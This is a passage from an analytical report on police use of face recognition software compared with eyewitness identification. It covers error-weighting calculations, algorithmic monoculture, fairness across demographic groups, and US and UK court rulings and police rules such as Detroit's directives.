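$$L = w \times (\text{wrongful identifications}) + (\text{missed culprits})$$

The procedure with the lowest *L* is best. Applied to the three procedures, with 1,000 suspects each and results rounded to the nearest ten, it gives:

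| Weight *w* | Ordinary lineup | Search, then lineup | Search, then other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 730 | 400 | 630 |
| 5 | 940 | 730 | 640 |
| 20 | 1,720 | 1,970 | 680 |

If someone thinks the two errors are equally bad, searching and then holding a lineup is the best procedure by a wide margin. Once *w* passes about 4, searching and then looking for other evidence is better. Once it passes about 12, searching and then holding a lineup is the worst of the three. The legal maxim that it is better to let ten guilty people escape than to punish one innocent person implies a *w* of at least 10.

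On these figures the ordinary lineup is never the best option, but that result depends on the assumptions. If half of the suspects from searches were innocent instead of a quarter, the ordinary lineup would be best for weights between about 1.2 and 1.5. And if other evidence confirmed fewer than about 42% of the guilty, ordinary lineups would find more culprits than searches followed by other evidence.

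A single weight cannot suit every crime. In the Williams case, the thief took about $3,800 of goods and police held Williams for about 30 hours, so it is hard to argue that missing the thief would have been worse than arresting him. A murderer who stays free is much more dangerous than a thief, but an innocent murder suspect also risks decades in prison. Both harms rise with the seriousness of the crime, so it is not obvious that *w* should fall for more serious crimes.

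Accusing an innocent person often also means missing the culprit, because police usually stop looking after a wrongful identification, whereas they may keep looking if they simply fail to identify the culprit. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) cites 158 exonerations in which DNA revealed the real culprits, who had gone on to commit 150 more violent crimes. Those cases are not typical, but they show why *w* should include more than the harm to the innocent person.

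Police already choose a weight whenever they set a threshold, usually without stating it. British police chiefs did so when they restored the lower threshold to recover lost leads. A force that gains leads and bears little of the harm from false ones has a reason to choose a low *w*. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026), a law article, treats such decision-makers as agents of the public who may put their own interests first. It proposes that a lopsided balance between the two kinds of error should create a presumption in favour of more disclosure, which the decision-maker could rebut. For face recognition, a regulator could ask a force to publish both error rates at its chosen threshold and justify the trade-off between them.

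### The same mistake, repeated

The loss function gives ten wrongful identifications of one person the same weight as one wrongful identification of each of ten people. That matters because face recognition software tends to repeat its errors. It returns the same face every time it is given the same probe image and gallery, and different pictures of one culprit may well lead to the same look-alike.

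Witnesses can repeat a mistake too. Fitzgerald describes the case of Thomas Haynesworth, an innocent man whom one victim identified in the street and four more then picked from lineups. A chance meeting in the street is another way for police to find a suspect by appearance, and Haynesworth's resemblance to the culprit probably misled all five victims.

A rough calculation shows how much a look-alike adds to this risk. Suppose one man commits ten robberies, each with a different witness, and police show an innocent suspect's photograph to all ten witnesses, who decide separately. If he is an ordinary innocent suspect, there is about a 4% chance that three or more witnesses pick him. If a face search found him, and each witness has a 33% chance of picking him, that chance rises to about 69%. Identifications by three witnesses who had never met would look like overwhelming evidence.

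The other seven witnesses should clear him, since about nine in ten would pick the real culprit. But that works only if police record that they did not pick him. In the 2013 survey of US police, 37% of agencies wrote a lineup report only when the witness identified the suspect.

The repetition can extend across forces, because every UK force searches the Police National Database with the same product. A second force that searches with the same picture therefore gets no second opinion. Computer scientists call this algorithmic monoculture. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) summarises the concern Kleinberg and Raghavan raised in 2021, that institutions sharing a model have perfectly correlated errors and lose the benefit of having several decision-makers. According to *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025), Kleinberg and Raghavan also found that decision-makers are sometimes better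 off using different, less precise algorithms than sharing one precise algorithm.

Buying face recognition products from different developers may not prevent them from making the same errors. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes evidence from 2022 that separate systems built from shared components tend to exclude the same individuals. Face recognition may have a similar problem, since combining two products in Towler and colleagues' test helped less than combining software with a person.

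Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, question whether a shared algorithm is so harmful. Critics fear that if firms all hired with the same algorithm, it would lock the same people out of every job. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs is fixed, so the same number of people end up jobless either way. For example, with three candidates, two jobs and random rankings, each candidate has a one in three chance of getting no job, whether or not the firms share an algorithm.

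Their argument also applies well to searches without a threshold. Every search for a person who is not in the gallery puts one innocent person first, so a national monopoly would not increase how often an innocent person comes first, but it would concentrate those results on fewer people. Searches with a threshold are different because they do not return a fixed number of people. If several forces looked for the same culprit with different products, each product could return a different innocent person, so variety could put more people at risk while sparing any one of them repeated accusations.

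Hedden and Raghavan also argue that a single algorithm can make discrimination easier to detect and remove. By the same logic, police could identify people whom a single national product repeatedly returns by mistake and warn reviewers about them, but only if forces recorded who had been cleared and shared the records. Hedden and Raghavan take most seriously the objection that a shared algorithm loses the "wisdom of crowds". They suggest combining several algorithms into one, though they doubt whether this is practical.

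To measure the problem, researchers must also decide how much agreement between products is too much. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that the answer depends on how they define independence and which models and test items they include. Two products may return the same innocent man because they share training data or because he looks like the culprit. Comparing their choices with those of people who see the same faces would help separate the two explanations.

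### What a regulator would need to know

Secrecy makes several of these quantities harder to measure. The *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024), filed in support of Porcha Woodruff, cites a Washington Post investigation of more than 1,000 criminal cases in 15 states in which police had used face recognition. Police routinely failed to tell the defendants.

The table lists what the calculation needs, apart from *w*, which is a judgement that no study can supply.

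| Quantity | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Share of ordinary lineups with an innocent suspect | One estimate, 65%, from Houston robberies |
| Chance that a witness picks an ordinary innocent suspect | About 7% to 8%, from an experiment and the Houston model |
| Share of wrong faces that reviewers accept | Laboratory tests only |
| Number of searches, and how many began with no other suspect | Totals for some forces; nobody has measured the split |
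| Share of culprits who are in the gallery | Nobody has measured it |
| Share of lineups after a search with an innocent suspect | Nobody has measured it |
| Chance that a witness picks a look-alike found by a search | Nobody has measured it; the 33% is illustrative |
| Chance that other evidence implicates an innocent suspect or confirms a guilty one | Nobody has measured it; the 1% and 50% are invented |
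| Culprits whom police would not have found without the software | Nobody has measured it |
| How often police searches return the same innocent person | Nobody has measured it |

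## Is it enough for software to err less than the people it replaces?

A lower error rate is a good reason to allow software, but it is not enough on its own. It could be enough if the software replaced the witness, made fewer mistakes for every group and left the accused able to challenge the result. Instead, police mostly use face recognition to choose the suspect they then show to a witness.

### The argument for yes

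The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If police cannot use the software, they will use the human procedure.
2. The software makes fewer mistakes than the human procedure.
3. A mistake does the same harm whoever makes it.
4. So refusing the software causes harm that a regulator could have avoided.

The economist Harold Demsetz made a general version of this argument in a 1969 essay, which Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) quotes at length. He criticised what he called the nirvana approach, in which people judge an existing arrangement inefficient because it falls short of an ideal one. He preferred to compare arrangements that could really exist. On this view, someone who rejects face recognition because it sometimes leads police to an innocent person is comparing it with a procedure that never does, and no such procedure exists.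 Demsetz still saw a use for ideals as standards. A regulator can measure how far the software and the witness each fall short of zero wrongful identifications and choose whichever comes closer.

Coglianese and Lai apply a similar idea to government decisions in *Algorithm v. Algorithm* (2022). They treat human judgement as an algorithm too, subject to limited memory, fatigue and racial prejudices, and ask which kind works better. In a shorter essay for The Regulatory Review, *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (2022), they add that officials should check that a system improves on the status quo but need not promise that it is perfect. Requiring this check puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce the software.

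The policy researcher William Crumpler applied a version of the argument to police searches in CSIS's *How Accurate are Facial Recognition Systems* (2020). He reasoned that when software only suggests candidates, people still do the matching, so in theory wrong matches should be no more common than without it. He conceded that high scores from the software might bias the person doing the matching.

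### What else could police do?

Police can choose among several identification procedures, so the result depends on which one the regulator compares with the software. Wixted and Mickes estimate that a confident witness is wrong about one time in five after a highly suggestive showup and about one time in twenty after a well-run lineup. If a procedure using software were wrong one time in ten, it would halve the error rate of a police force that relies on such showups but double that of a force that runs good lineups. A regulator that compared the software with each force's current practice would therefore approve it only for the force using suggestive showups.

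A regulator can avoid rewarding bad practice by comparing the software with the best procedure the force could realistically adopt. A well-run lineup is a real arrangement that some forces already use, so this fits Demsetz's approach. But he also warned against the "people could be different" fallacy. Few US agencies report running fully blind lineups, so a regulator should not assume that every force will adopt them as soon as the software is gone.

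Supporters of the software also often describe an ideal search, in which a trained reviewer checks the result and detectives then look for other evidence. According to Inquest, some US police departments require such evidence before a lineup, but it is unclear how often officers follow the rule. A fair comparison looks at how police actually conduct both lineups and face recognition searches.

The software can also displace a better lead. Inquest describes the case of Michael Oliver, whom Detroit police arrested after somebody grabbed a teacher's phone and broke it. The teacher had named a former student, Terry, as the culprit. After a face recognition search returned Oliver, police dropped that lead without interviewing any students, and the teacher then picked Oliver from a lineup. Oliver had a narrower face than the culprit, and tattoos on his arms and above his eye that the culprit lacked.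 He lost his job and his car, and the case stayed open for months. Without the software, the police would have had a name to check, which is better than asking a witness to pick out a stranger.

Software for identifying suspects differs from self-driving cars because police can also accuse nobody. People who cannot ride in a self-driving car will still travel, mostly in cars that people drive. But if police have no witness and cannot search for a face, they may make no arrest, which leaves the crime unsolved but does not expose an innocent person to a witness's mistake.

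For some crimes, eyewitness identification was never a realistic option, so there is no human procedure to compare the software with. Bowen describes a man who filmed himself among the rioters at the US Capitol in January 2021. The FBI found him by comparing the video with driver's licence photographs, and prosecutors had charged him within about two weeks. Supporters can reasonably say that the software found a suspect whom police would otherwise have struggled to find, but a regulator has to weigh that benefit against the innocent people whom similar searches return.

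### Does the software make fewer mistakes?

Software can do better than people on a single task and still make the whole investigation worse. FaceNet made fewer mistakes than witnesses on the same lineups, but in the earlier illustration, a search followed by a lineup led to more wrongful identifications than an ordinary lineup. Extra searches and repeated errors could widen that gap.

The strangers that software selects as candidates are harder for reviewers to reject, and probably for witnesses too. Crumpler's reasoning therefore fails here too, because he assumed that matching is no harder when software supplies the candidates.

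Coglianese and Lai say that a digital system needs a precisely defined goal and relevant, up-to-date data. Face recognition has an unusually clear goal, because two photographs either show the same person or they do not. The data requirement is harder to meet, because police often cannot tell whether a search found the right person, so they cannot show that the software improved on what they did before. On a strict reading of Coglianese and Lai, a regulator should allow only a trial that collects this evidence.

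Comparing error rates also leaves out the risks of software that works. Crumpler expected these risks to make up a growing share of the total, because governments and companies could use the technology to track people through public places. Eyewitnesses cannot do that on a large scale. A regulator would have to consider tracking even if the software never made a mistake, especially with live cameras.

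### Is a wrong match harder to fight than a wrong witness?

A wrong match can be harder to challenge because the defendant may not get the records. Inquest gives the example of Francisco Arteaga, whom police accused of robbing a phone repair shop at gunpoint. New Jersey state police analysts searched for the robber's face, found no match and offered to try again with a better picture. Detectives instead sent the footage to New York City's police, who took their own stills from it and got a possible match with Arteaga's 2019 mugshot. Two shop employees then picked him from separate lineups.

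Arteaga said he had been visiting relatives. He asked for information about the software's reliability, and an appeals court agreed that he should have it. But the state then argued, largely successfully, that the court could not compel the release of records held outside New Jersey. He pleaded guilty after nearly four years in jail awaiting trial. The case shows how hard a match can be to challenge, but it isn't evidence of how often matches are wrong, because nobody has established that he was innocent.

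In principle, a face recognition match is easier to check than an eyewitness's memory. An expert could repeat the search, try other stills from the same video and look at the rest of the candidate list. In Arteaga's case, the defence could have asked why one search found nothing and another found him. The obstacle was access to the records, and a regulator could make access a condition of using the software.

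Critics also fear that software carries too much authority. Inquest argues that people see the software's matches as scientific and objective, but cites no measurements of how jurors react. Eyewitnesses are already very persuasive. Bowen quotes Supreme Court Justice William Brennan, who wrote in 1981 that there is "almost nothing more convincing" than a live person who points at the defendant. If police use the match only as a lead, the jury may not hear about it. The software's authority probably matters more before trial, when a detective drops another suspect, as in Oliver's case, or a judge reads about a "93% match" in a warrant application, as in Robert Dillon's.

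Another objection is that nobody answers for a machine's mistake. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, discuss this "accountability gap" in AI systems that act without human approval. Developers know their model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it, and customers may not know those weaknesses. Reed and colleagues do not think responsibility shifts when the AI only presents information and a person decides, although they warn that the person may end up approving whatever the AI suggests. A face recognition system that gives police a list of candidates leaves the decision to them, so they remain responsible for what they do with the list.

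Software and witnesses also differ less in accountability than it first appears, since a witness who makes an honest mistake does not normally face punishment. In both procedures, the people who can answer for a wrongful arrest are mainly the police who chose the suspect, ran the lineup and decided what else to check.

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) argues that people need the threat of dismissal or disgrace because they have motives to behave badly, and that a machine has no such motives. This may be true of the software, but the people who operate it do have such motives. British police chiefs, for example, restored a lower match threshold because forces wanted more leads. A regulator could require each force to name a senior officer who answers for the threshold and for the checks that follow a match.

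Governments more often require a human to check the result. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, criticises this remedy, which has become a central part of regulation around the world. The experiments on reviewers give his criticism some support, because a reviewer who accepts a fifth of the most convincing false matches can be blamed for mistakes without doing much to prevent them.

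### The double standard

Philosophers and lawyers disagree about the wider question of whether machines should have to explain their decisions better than people do. Zerilli and colleagues say that machines generally should not. The reasons people give for their decisions are often rationalisations they produce afterwards. A witness who says "it was his eyes" may sincerely believe it without knowing how her brain recognised the face. Courts can do little about much of this. Appeal judges, for example, are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible.

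Zerilli and colleagues would therefore ask software for the kind of explanation people accept from one another, such as which factors counted most or what change would have altered the result. They would make the standard depend on the stakes, whether a person or software decides. They object to a 2018 UK House of Lords committee recommendation against deploying AI that substantially affects someone's life unless it can fully explain its decisions. Applied to face recognition, such a rule could exclude the software but still allow identification by eyewitnesses, who cannot fully explain their choices either.

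Human decisions are also audited less often than they should be. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines more than 22,000 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which was possible because a court settlement had opened the data. Across matched similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same result 76% of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. One pair disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger.

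These figures show inconsistency, but not which magistrate was right. Manchanda and colleagues also read a sample of the decisions that their models could not explain. The models failed on all of them because of recording errors or facts missing from the database, such as charges in another county or details of the case. In some cases the magistrate knew something that a formula would have missed, which is some reason to keep people involved.

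Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend the double standard. One of their examples is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor gave the plane's control software the wrong angle, and the software pushed the nose down. Explaining that the design relied heavily on one sensor is more useful than saying the software "believed" the plane was climbing, because a designer can change the design. People can inspect and redesign software far more easily than a brain, so Günther and Kasirzadeh think we bear more responsibility for its mistakes and should hold it to a higher standard by default.

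They also doubt that every system can give human-style reasons. An image-recognition network combines pixels into mathematical features that may not correspond to anything a person would name. For example, an expert cannot simply read "wide nose" from a face recognition template. Another program can produce a plausible explanation, but that explanation may not describe what the network did.

Another objection, from Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, is that people are opaque in ways that are stable and similar from one person to the next, so we know roughly what to expect from them. AI systems, by contrast, vary, change quickly and may hide new kinds of discrimination. Face recognition partly fits this description, since the gaps in error rates between demographic groups in NIST's tests varied greatly from one product to another.

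But NIST found those differences without looking inside the products. A regulator can measure error rates on thousands of faces even if nobody can explain a single match, and a wrong match is still wrong if it has a good explanation. Thorough testing therefore seems more useful than an explanation of how the software works when deciding whether to allow it. An individual suspect, however, needs the probe image, the score, the threshold and the other candidates. Zerilli and colleagues are closer to their critics on this point than the dispute suggests, since both sides want transparency where it is easy to provide, and these records should be easy to keep.

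Zerilli and colleagues concede that if AI could become much more accurate and less discriminatory than people, a stricter standard for it would probably be justified, because regulation should bring out the best AI can do. Face recognition may already meet that description on good photographs.

### What the public demands

People do seem to want machines to be much safer than humans, at least on the road. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk. From the answers they derived three levels, which Insurance Journal (2018) summarised:

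| Self-driving cars compared with human drivers | Public view |
|---|---|
| Less safe | Unacceptable |
| Four to five times as safe (75–80% fewer deaths) | Tolerable |
| About 100 times as safe | Broadly acceptable |

Liu, Wang and Vincent got the same figure of four to five times in studies in China and South Korea.

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, studied why people want self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers, in three studies with 4,566 people. Most people overrate their own driving, and the safer they think they are, the more safety they demand from the car. This doesn't apply directly to policing, because a suspect does not choose between the software and his own skill. But people also overrate their ability to match faces, as Merino and colleagues found with blurred pictures. If the public overestimates eyewitnesses, it will demand too much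 accuracy from software.

Psychologists call a broader version of this preference algorithm aversion. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) defines it as preferring human forecasters or decision-makers even though algorithms generally do better. The paper also describes a softer form, in which people prefer humans without clear evidence about which does better. In the best-known experiments (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), people became less willing to rely on an algorithm after watching it make forecasts, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster. Part of the reason may be that people wrongly believe they understand human decisions and so worry less about them, as Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues suggest in research described by Young (2022) for the British Psychological Society.

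Distrust of algorithms can coexist with automation bias. People who distrust an algorithm in a survey are in a different position from a detective who has no other leads and sees a face with a high score beside it, so police could rely on the software too much while the public trusts it too little.

Following public preferences can also leave people worse off. Suppose witnesses in a city wrongly identify 100 people a year, and replacement software would wrongly identify 40. A regulator who demanded a four- to fivefold improvement would refuse the software until that number fell to between 20 and 25. Until then, 60 more people a year would be wrongly identified than if the regulator had accepted it, and bias in favour of human judgement is a poor reason to allow that.

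When the evidence comes from tests, it may still be sensible to require software to err far less often than witnesses. Even the best software failed far more often on kiosk pictures than on good mugshots, so a regulator who sees only the mugshot score should require far more than a small lead over witnesses. Once police have measured the software's errors in their real cases, most of this reason for a large margin disappears.

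Public trust matters too, even when people have misjudged the risks. Bowen warns that police could damage that trust by using face recognition without rules. If victims stop reporting crimes or witnesses stop cooperating, police will solve fewer cases. That risk could justify explaining the software better or introducing it more slowly, but a loss of trust would not make the software less accurate than a witness.

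### Fewer mistakes, shared less equally

The hardest case is software that makes fewer mistakes overall but more for one group. Suppose police test 1,000 innocent suspects, 900 from a majority group and 100 from a minority. The table compares two hypothetical products with witnesses, whose error rates are close to those from the earlier calculation of the cross-race effect.

| | Majority wrongly identified | Minority wrongly identified | Total |
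|---|---|---|---|
| Witnesses | 72 (8%) | 11 (11%) | 83 |
| Product X | 18 (2%) | 6 (6%) | 24 |
| Product Y | 18 (2%) | 15 (15%) | 33 |

Product X's mistakes are spread less equally between the two groups than the witnesses' are. A minority suspect is three times as likely as a majority suspect to be wrongly identified by X, compared with about 1.4 times for witnesses. But X wrongly identifies fewer people in both groups, so refusing it for the sake of equality would lead to five more wrongful identifications in the minority and 54 more in the majority. It makes more sense to allow X and press the developer to close the gap.

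Product Y cuts the total by 60% and still makes things worse for the minority. The total is a bad guide here because it depends on the size of the group. Write *n*<sub>g</sub> for the number of innocent suspects in group *g*, *h*<sub>g</sub> for the witnesses' error rate and *s*<sub>g</sub> for the software's. Two possible tests are:

$$\text{fewer mistakes overall:}\quad \sum_g n_g s_g < \sum_g n_g h_g \qquad\qquad \text{no group worse off:}\quad s_g \le h_g \ \text{ for every } g$$

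Y makes fewer mistakes overall whenever the minority makes up less than 60% of the innocent suspects. The smaller the group, the more easily gains for everyone else can outweigh its losses. With 100 minority suspects, Y spares 54 majority suspects and harms four more minority suspects, so a regulator would have to count each minority case as 13.5 times as bad as a majority case to reject Y. With 500 suspects from each group, a weight of 1.5 would be enough, even though the product and its effect on any one minority suspect are the same.

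A supporter of Y could compare individuals instead of totals. Each majority suspect's risk falls by six percentage points and each minority suspect's rises by four, so a majority suspect would lose more if Y were refused than a minority suspect would if it were adopted. But the minority started with the higher risk, which is a reason to give its loss more weight. And if police tested members of the minority 2.4 times as often per head, as the British arrest figures suggest for Black people, the average member's risk would rise by 2.4 × 4, or 9.6, on a scale where the average majority member's falls by 6. Y would then fail the comparison between individuals too.

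Zerilli and colleagues point out that people face this kind of conflict as well as machines. Several definitions of fairness are mathematically incompatible, and a human who follows fixed rules runs into the same limits. That is a good reason not to demand perfect fairness from software, but it is a weaker defence of Y, because witnesses' mistakes fall on different groups depending on who the witness is, while Y's fall more heavily on the same group in every case.

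A regulator may have options beyond choosing between Y and the witnesses. It could raise Y's threshold for everyone, which would cut false matches but miss more culprits. It could instead set a stricter threshold for the minority alone. This could equalise false matches, but police would have to classify people by race, and Y might miss more culprits from that group, leaving more of their victims' cases unsolved.

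Requiring independent evidence for everyone avoids racial classification. If this evidence wrongly implicated 1% of innocent suspects, as in the earlier example, Y's rates would fall from 2% and 15% to 0.02% and 0.15%. The minority would still face 7.5 times the majority's risk, but the difference would shrink from 13 percentage points to 0.13. However, some guilty people would go free (half of the guilty, using the earlier invented figures).

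Zerilli and colleagues also expect bias to be easier to correct in software than in people, because developers can train software on more varied pictures. The case of the British police software partly supports this, because its Idemia replacement did much better in the laboratory's test, and nobody has found a comparable fix for the cross-race effect. But the old software stayed in use for more than a year after police leaders learned of its bias. A regulator who allows an unequal product because it can be corrected should set a date for the correction and withdraw permission if the developer misses it.

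### Where the main positions disagree

The disagreement is partly about which rule a regulator should adopt. The two products show how much the choice matters.

| Rule | Product X | Product Y |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer mistakes in total than witnesses | Allow | Allow |
| Fewer mistakes than witnesses for every group | Allow | Refuse |
| At least four times fewer mistakes in total | Refuse | Refuse |
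| No greater ratio between groups than witnesses have | Refuse | Refuse |

The rule that every group must be safer seems the best of these as a minimum. It allows X, and it prevents the majority's gains from justifying the minority's losses. The rule still needs the right baseline, so a police force with poor lineups should have to show that the software does better than the lineups the force could reasonably run.

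Coglianese and Lai would decide case by case and mainly want evidence of improvement. Zerilli and colleagues would usually hold people and software to the same standard. Günther and Kasirzadeh, like Hill, want more transparency from software than from people, but that does not commit them to banning an accurate product. New evidence could narrow these differences, especially a count of the innocent people police pursue after a face recognition search.

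Inquest's objection would hold even if face recognition made fewer errors. The essay argues that eyewitness identification and face recognition are both flawed tools that help police imprison poor people and people of colour, and that new technology works alongside old methods instead of replacing them. The known wrongful arrests support the claim that the two work together. But banning only the software would leave police with the eyewitness procedure that Inquest also condemns. Anyone who rejects the comparison for this reason therefore also needs to support restrictions on eyewitness evidence, such as requiring independent evidence before police charge someone a witness has picked out.

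## What have courts and regulators asked for?

US courts admit eyewitness evidence without asking how often witnesses are wrong. Rules on face recognition mostly limit what police may do with a match, and none of the main ones requires police to show that the software is wrong less often than a witness. Such comparisons are easier to find in other fields, such as self-driving cars, breast screening and bail.

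### The test for eyewitnesses

In 1970 an undercover officer bought heroin through a partly open apartment door in Hartford, Connecticut. He described the seller to a colleague, who left a single photograph on the officer's desk. Two days later the officer identified the man in it as the seller. In *Manson v. Brathwaite* (1977), the US Supreme Court accepted that the procedure was needlessly suggestive but allowed the evidence because it judged the identification reliable.

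Judges still apply the test from that case. They first ask whether police used an unnecessarily suggestive procedure. If so, they weigh the suggestion against five signs of reliability: how good a view the witness had, how much attention they paid, how accurate their earlier description was, how certain they were when making the identification, and how much time had passed since the crime.

Judges don't use an error rate here, and a suggestive procedure can distort the signs of reliability they do use. Gary Wells and Deah Quinlivan pointed out in a 2009 review that judges learn about the witness's view, attention and certainty mostly from the witness. An officer who says "good, that's him" can inflate the witness's account of all three, so a more suggestive procedure may make the identification look more reliable.

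The test also does not account for the look-alike effect, which can mislead a witness even when the lineup is fair. The buyer who picked Jalil Richardson in Jacksonville had spent about 30 minutes with the car thief, so a judge would have counted that time in favour of the identification. In *Perry v. New Hampshire* (2012), the Supreme Court ruled that judges need to screen an identification only if police arranged the suggestive circumstances. It is an open question whether choosing a suspect by software counts as arranging them.

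Some state courts have gone further than the federal test. In *State v. Henderson* (2011), the New Jersey Supreme Court decided after a long review of the research that the test did not measure reliability adequately. New Jersey defendants who show some evidence of suggestion can have a hearing on everything that might have affected the witness's memory, and judges give juries fuller instructions about those influences. In *State v. Lawson* (2012), the Oregon Supreme Court made prosecutors show that an identification rests on what the witness actually saw. Both rulings bring the research into court, but neither sets a maximum error rate for identifications.

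Under *R v Turnbull* (1976), English judges must warn juries about the special risk of mistaken identification. If the identification is poor and nothing else supports it, the judge must stop the case. Some police forces now apply a similar rule to face matches, but the *Turnbull* rule applies at trial, when the accused may already have spent months in jail.

### Probable cause and the Woodruff case

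Prosecutors dropped the charges against Robert Dillon, Jalil Richardson and Porcha Woodruff before trial, so the *Manson* test did not protect them. Police needed only probable cause to arrest them, a much lower standard than proof of guilt and one that the Supreme Court has refused to define as a percentage. In the earlier illustration, a suspect whom a witness picks after a face search has a 24% or a 74% chance of being guilty, depending on how good the search was, and the law sets no percentage for deciding whether either is high enough for an arrest.

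Woodruff lost her lawsuit against the detective who had applied for her arrest warrant. In its *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan explained that she had to prove either that the application was inadequate on its face or that the detective had knowingly or recklessly misled the magistrate about something important. The application reported that the victim had spent hours with the culprit and had picked Woodruff from a photo lineup. The detective had not known that Woodruff was pregnant, and another officer had chosen the eight-year-old photograph of her for the lineup. Woodruff's criminal record mentioned a tattoo that the detective had not seen on the woman in the footage. The judge thought that omitting this from the application might have been negligent, but negligence was not enough for Woodruff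 to win.

Police had another lead. The day before the lineup, they caught a man driving the victim's stolen car and showed him a picture of the woman. He said she was a Facebook friend called Trinidad, the same name the victim had given. Woodruff argued that a little more investigation would have cleared her, but she cited no law requiring a detective who knew of nothing pointing to innocence to keep looking.

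The judge did not decide whether the software had spoiled the lineup. The ACLU (2024) had argued that a witness identification based only on a face search is inherently suggestive, but Woodruff's lawyer declined to adopt the argument. The judge still discussed it at length, noting that the probe was a low-quality still of a woman whose hat hid her forehead and eyebrows, and that the culprit may not have been in the database. She also found no evidence of how the examiner had narrowed 73 candidates to one. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Woodruff's lawyer planned to appeal.

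Even if Woodruff had won that argument, the detective would probably not have paid damages. US officials have "qualified immunity" from damages unless earlier cases clearly established that their conduct was unlawful, and the judge knew of no earlier case like this one. Immunity also protects officers who mishandle witnesses. Law360's *Mich. Judge Tosses Exonerated Man's Civil Rights Suit* (2026) reports on Mack Howell, who spent about six years in prison for a robbery before prosecutors agreed to vacate his conviction. A federal judge ruled that the detective's handling of a photo lineup had not violated clearly established law.

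### The Kentucky ruling

A match that no witness supported has fared worse in court. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud in 2024, but prosecutors dropped the case after he proved that he had not been at the bank. On 6 November 2026, US District Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit. According to ID Tech, which quotes a Reuters report, the judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He saw good reason to think that no judge would have signed the warrant if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

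This is an early ruling, made at a stage when a judge assumes that the plaintiff's account is true. The detective, Ryan Kilmer, denies wrongdoing, and the judge refused him immunity only for now. But the decision could matter in other lawsuits. The judge in Woodruff's case noted that courts may look to decisions from within the same federal circuit when they ask whether officers had fair warning. Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee share a circuit, so a detective there who arrests somebody on a match alone will now find it harder to claim that he had no warning.

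The ruling leaves open how much corroboration is enough. A lineup pick is the easiest kind to get, but the look-alike effect weakens it more than any other kind. If courts accept lineup picks without question, the ruling could encourage detectives to hold a lineup right after a face recognition search.

### Leads that never face a test in court

Most US police rules call a face match a "lead", as Florence's policy did, according to Osorio's complaint. The Kentucky League of Cities (2025) offers police a sample policy under which the face recognition process does not by itself establish probable cause for an arrest or a search. Such a rule places little burden on a department and is easy to evade, because a detective can describe the match to a judge as stronger evidence than it is.

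That is the dispute in *State v. Tolbert* (Calabrese, 2025), an Ohio appeal judgment in a Cleveland murder case. Street cameras recorded a man shooting another in February 2024. Six days later, detectives watching a live camera saw a man with a similar build, hairstyle, clothes and walk. They followed his route to a shop and took stills from the shop's video. A regional police intelligence centre searched with Clearview AI's software and named Qeyeon Tolbert, who was on parole at an address near the shooting. A detective told a judge that police had "received an identification". He did not mention face recognition, or the centre's warning that its results were only leads and should not be included in any court filing.

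Police searched the apartment and found a pistol and a black Adidas tracksuit. The trial judge threw out the evidence, comparing the match to a tip from an anonymous informant. In September 2025 the appeal court reversed that decision and sent the case back to him, because he had not ruled on whether the application contained false or misleading statements. By April 2026 prosecutors were appealing again. *Ohio v. Tolbert* (2026), from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL), summarises a brief for the defence by civil liberties and innocence groups.

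Even a correct match by the software would have shown only that Tolbert was the man in the shop. Detectives linked that man to the shooter by his clothes and the way he walked. A warrant application that described both steps would have let the judge weigh each one.

The "lead only" label keeps a weak match away from the jury, but it also shields the software from one of the few legal tests that consider error rates. Under *Daubert*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision, US judges assessing scientific evidence should consider a technique's known or potential error rate, among other things. Tolbert asked for a *Daubert* hearing on the software but didn't get one, because prosecutors said they would not use the match at trial. Eyewitnesses aren't subject to that test either, because they testify about what they saw and not as experts.

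### Detroit's rules

Detroit now has some of the strictest rules in the United States on police use of face recognition because of Robert Williams's lawsuit. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024) contains the settlement and the police directives, which the city's Board of Police Commissioners approved in May 2024. The court can enforce them for four years.

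Under the directives, police may run face recognition searches only on still images, and only when investigating robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide or first-degree home invasion. Williams was suspected of stealing from a shop, so police could not lawfully repeat the search in his case. A second examiner and a supervisor must agree with the first examiner's choice of match. Officers who break the policy face dismissal.

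The most important rules limit what police may do after a match. They may not arrest anyone or ask for a warrant based on a match and a lineup identification without "additional independent reliable evidence". They also need reliable evidence from another source before holding the lineup, which is where the look-alike effect arises. The person viewing the lineup must have seen the culprit in person, which the security contractor who picked Williams had not. Officers may not tell a witness that face recognition software was used.

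Every lead report must include a warning that a result "will always be false when the suspect does not have a photo" in the database. The report must also show the probe before and after any editing, and give the number and dates of the candidate's other photographs in the database. If the database held five photographs of a man and the search returned only the oldest, a defence lawyer could ask why the other four scored lower.

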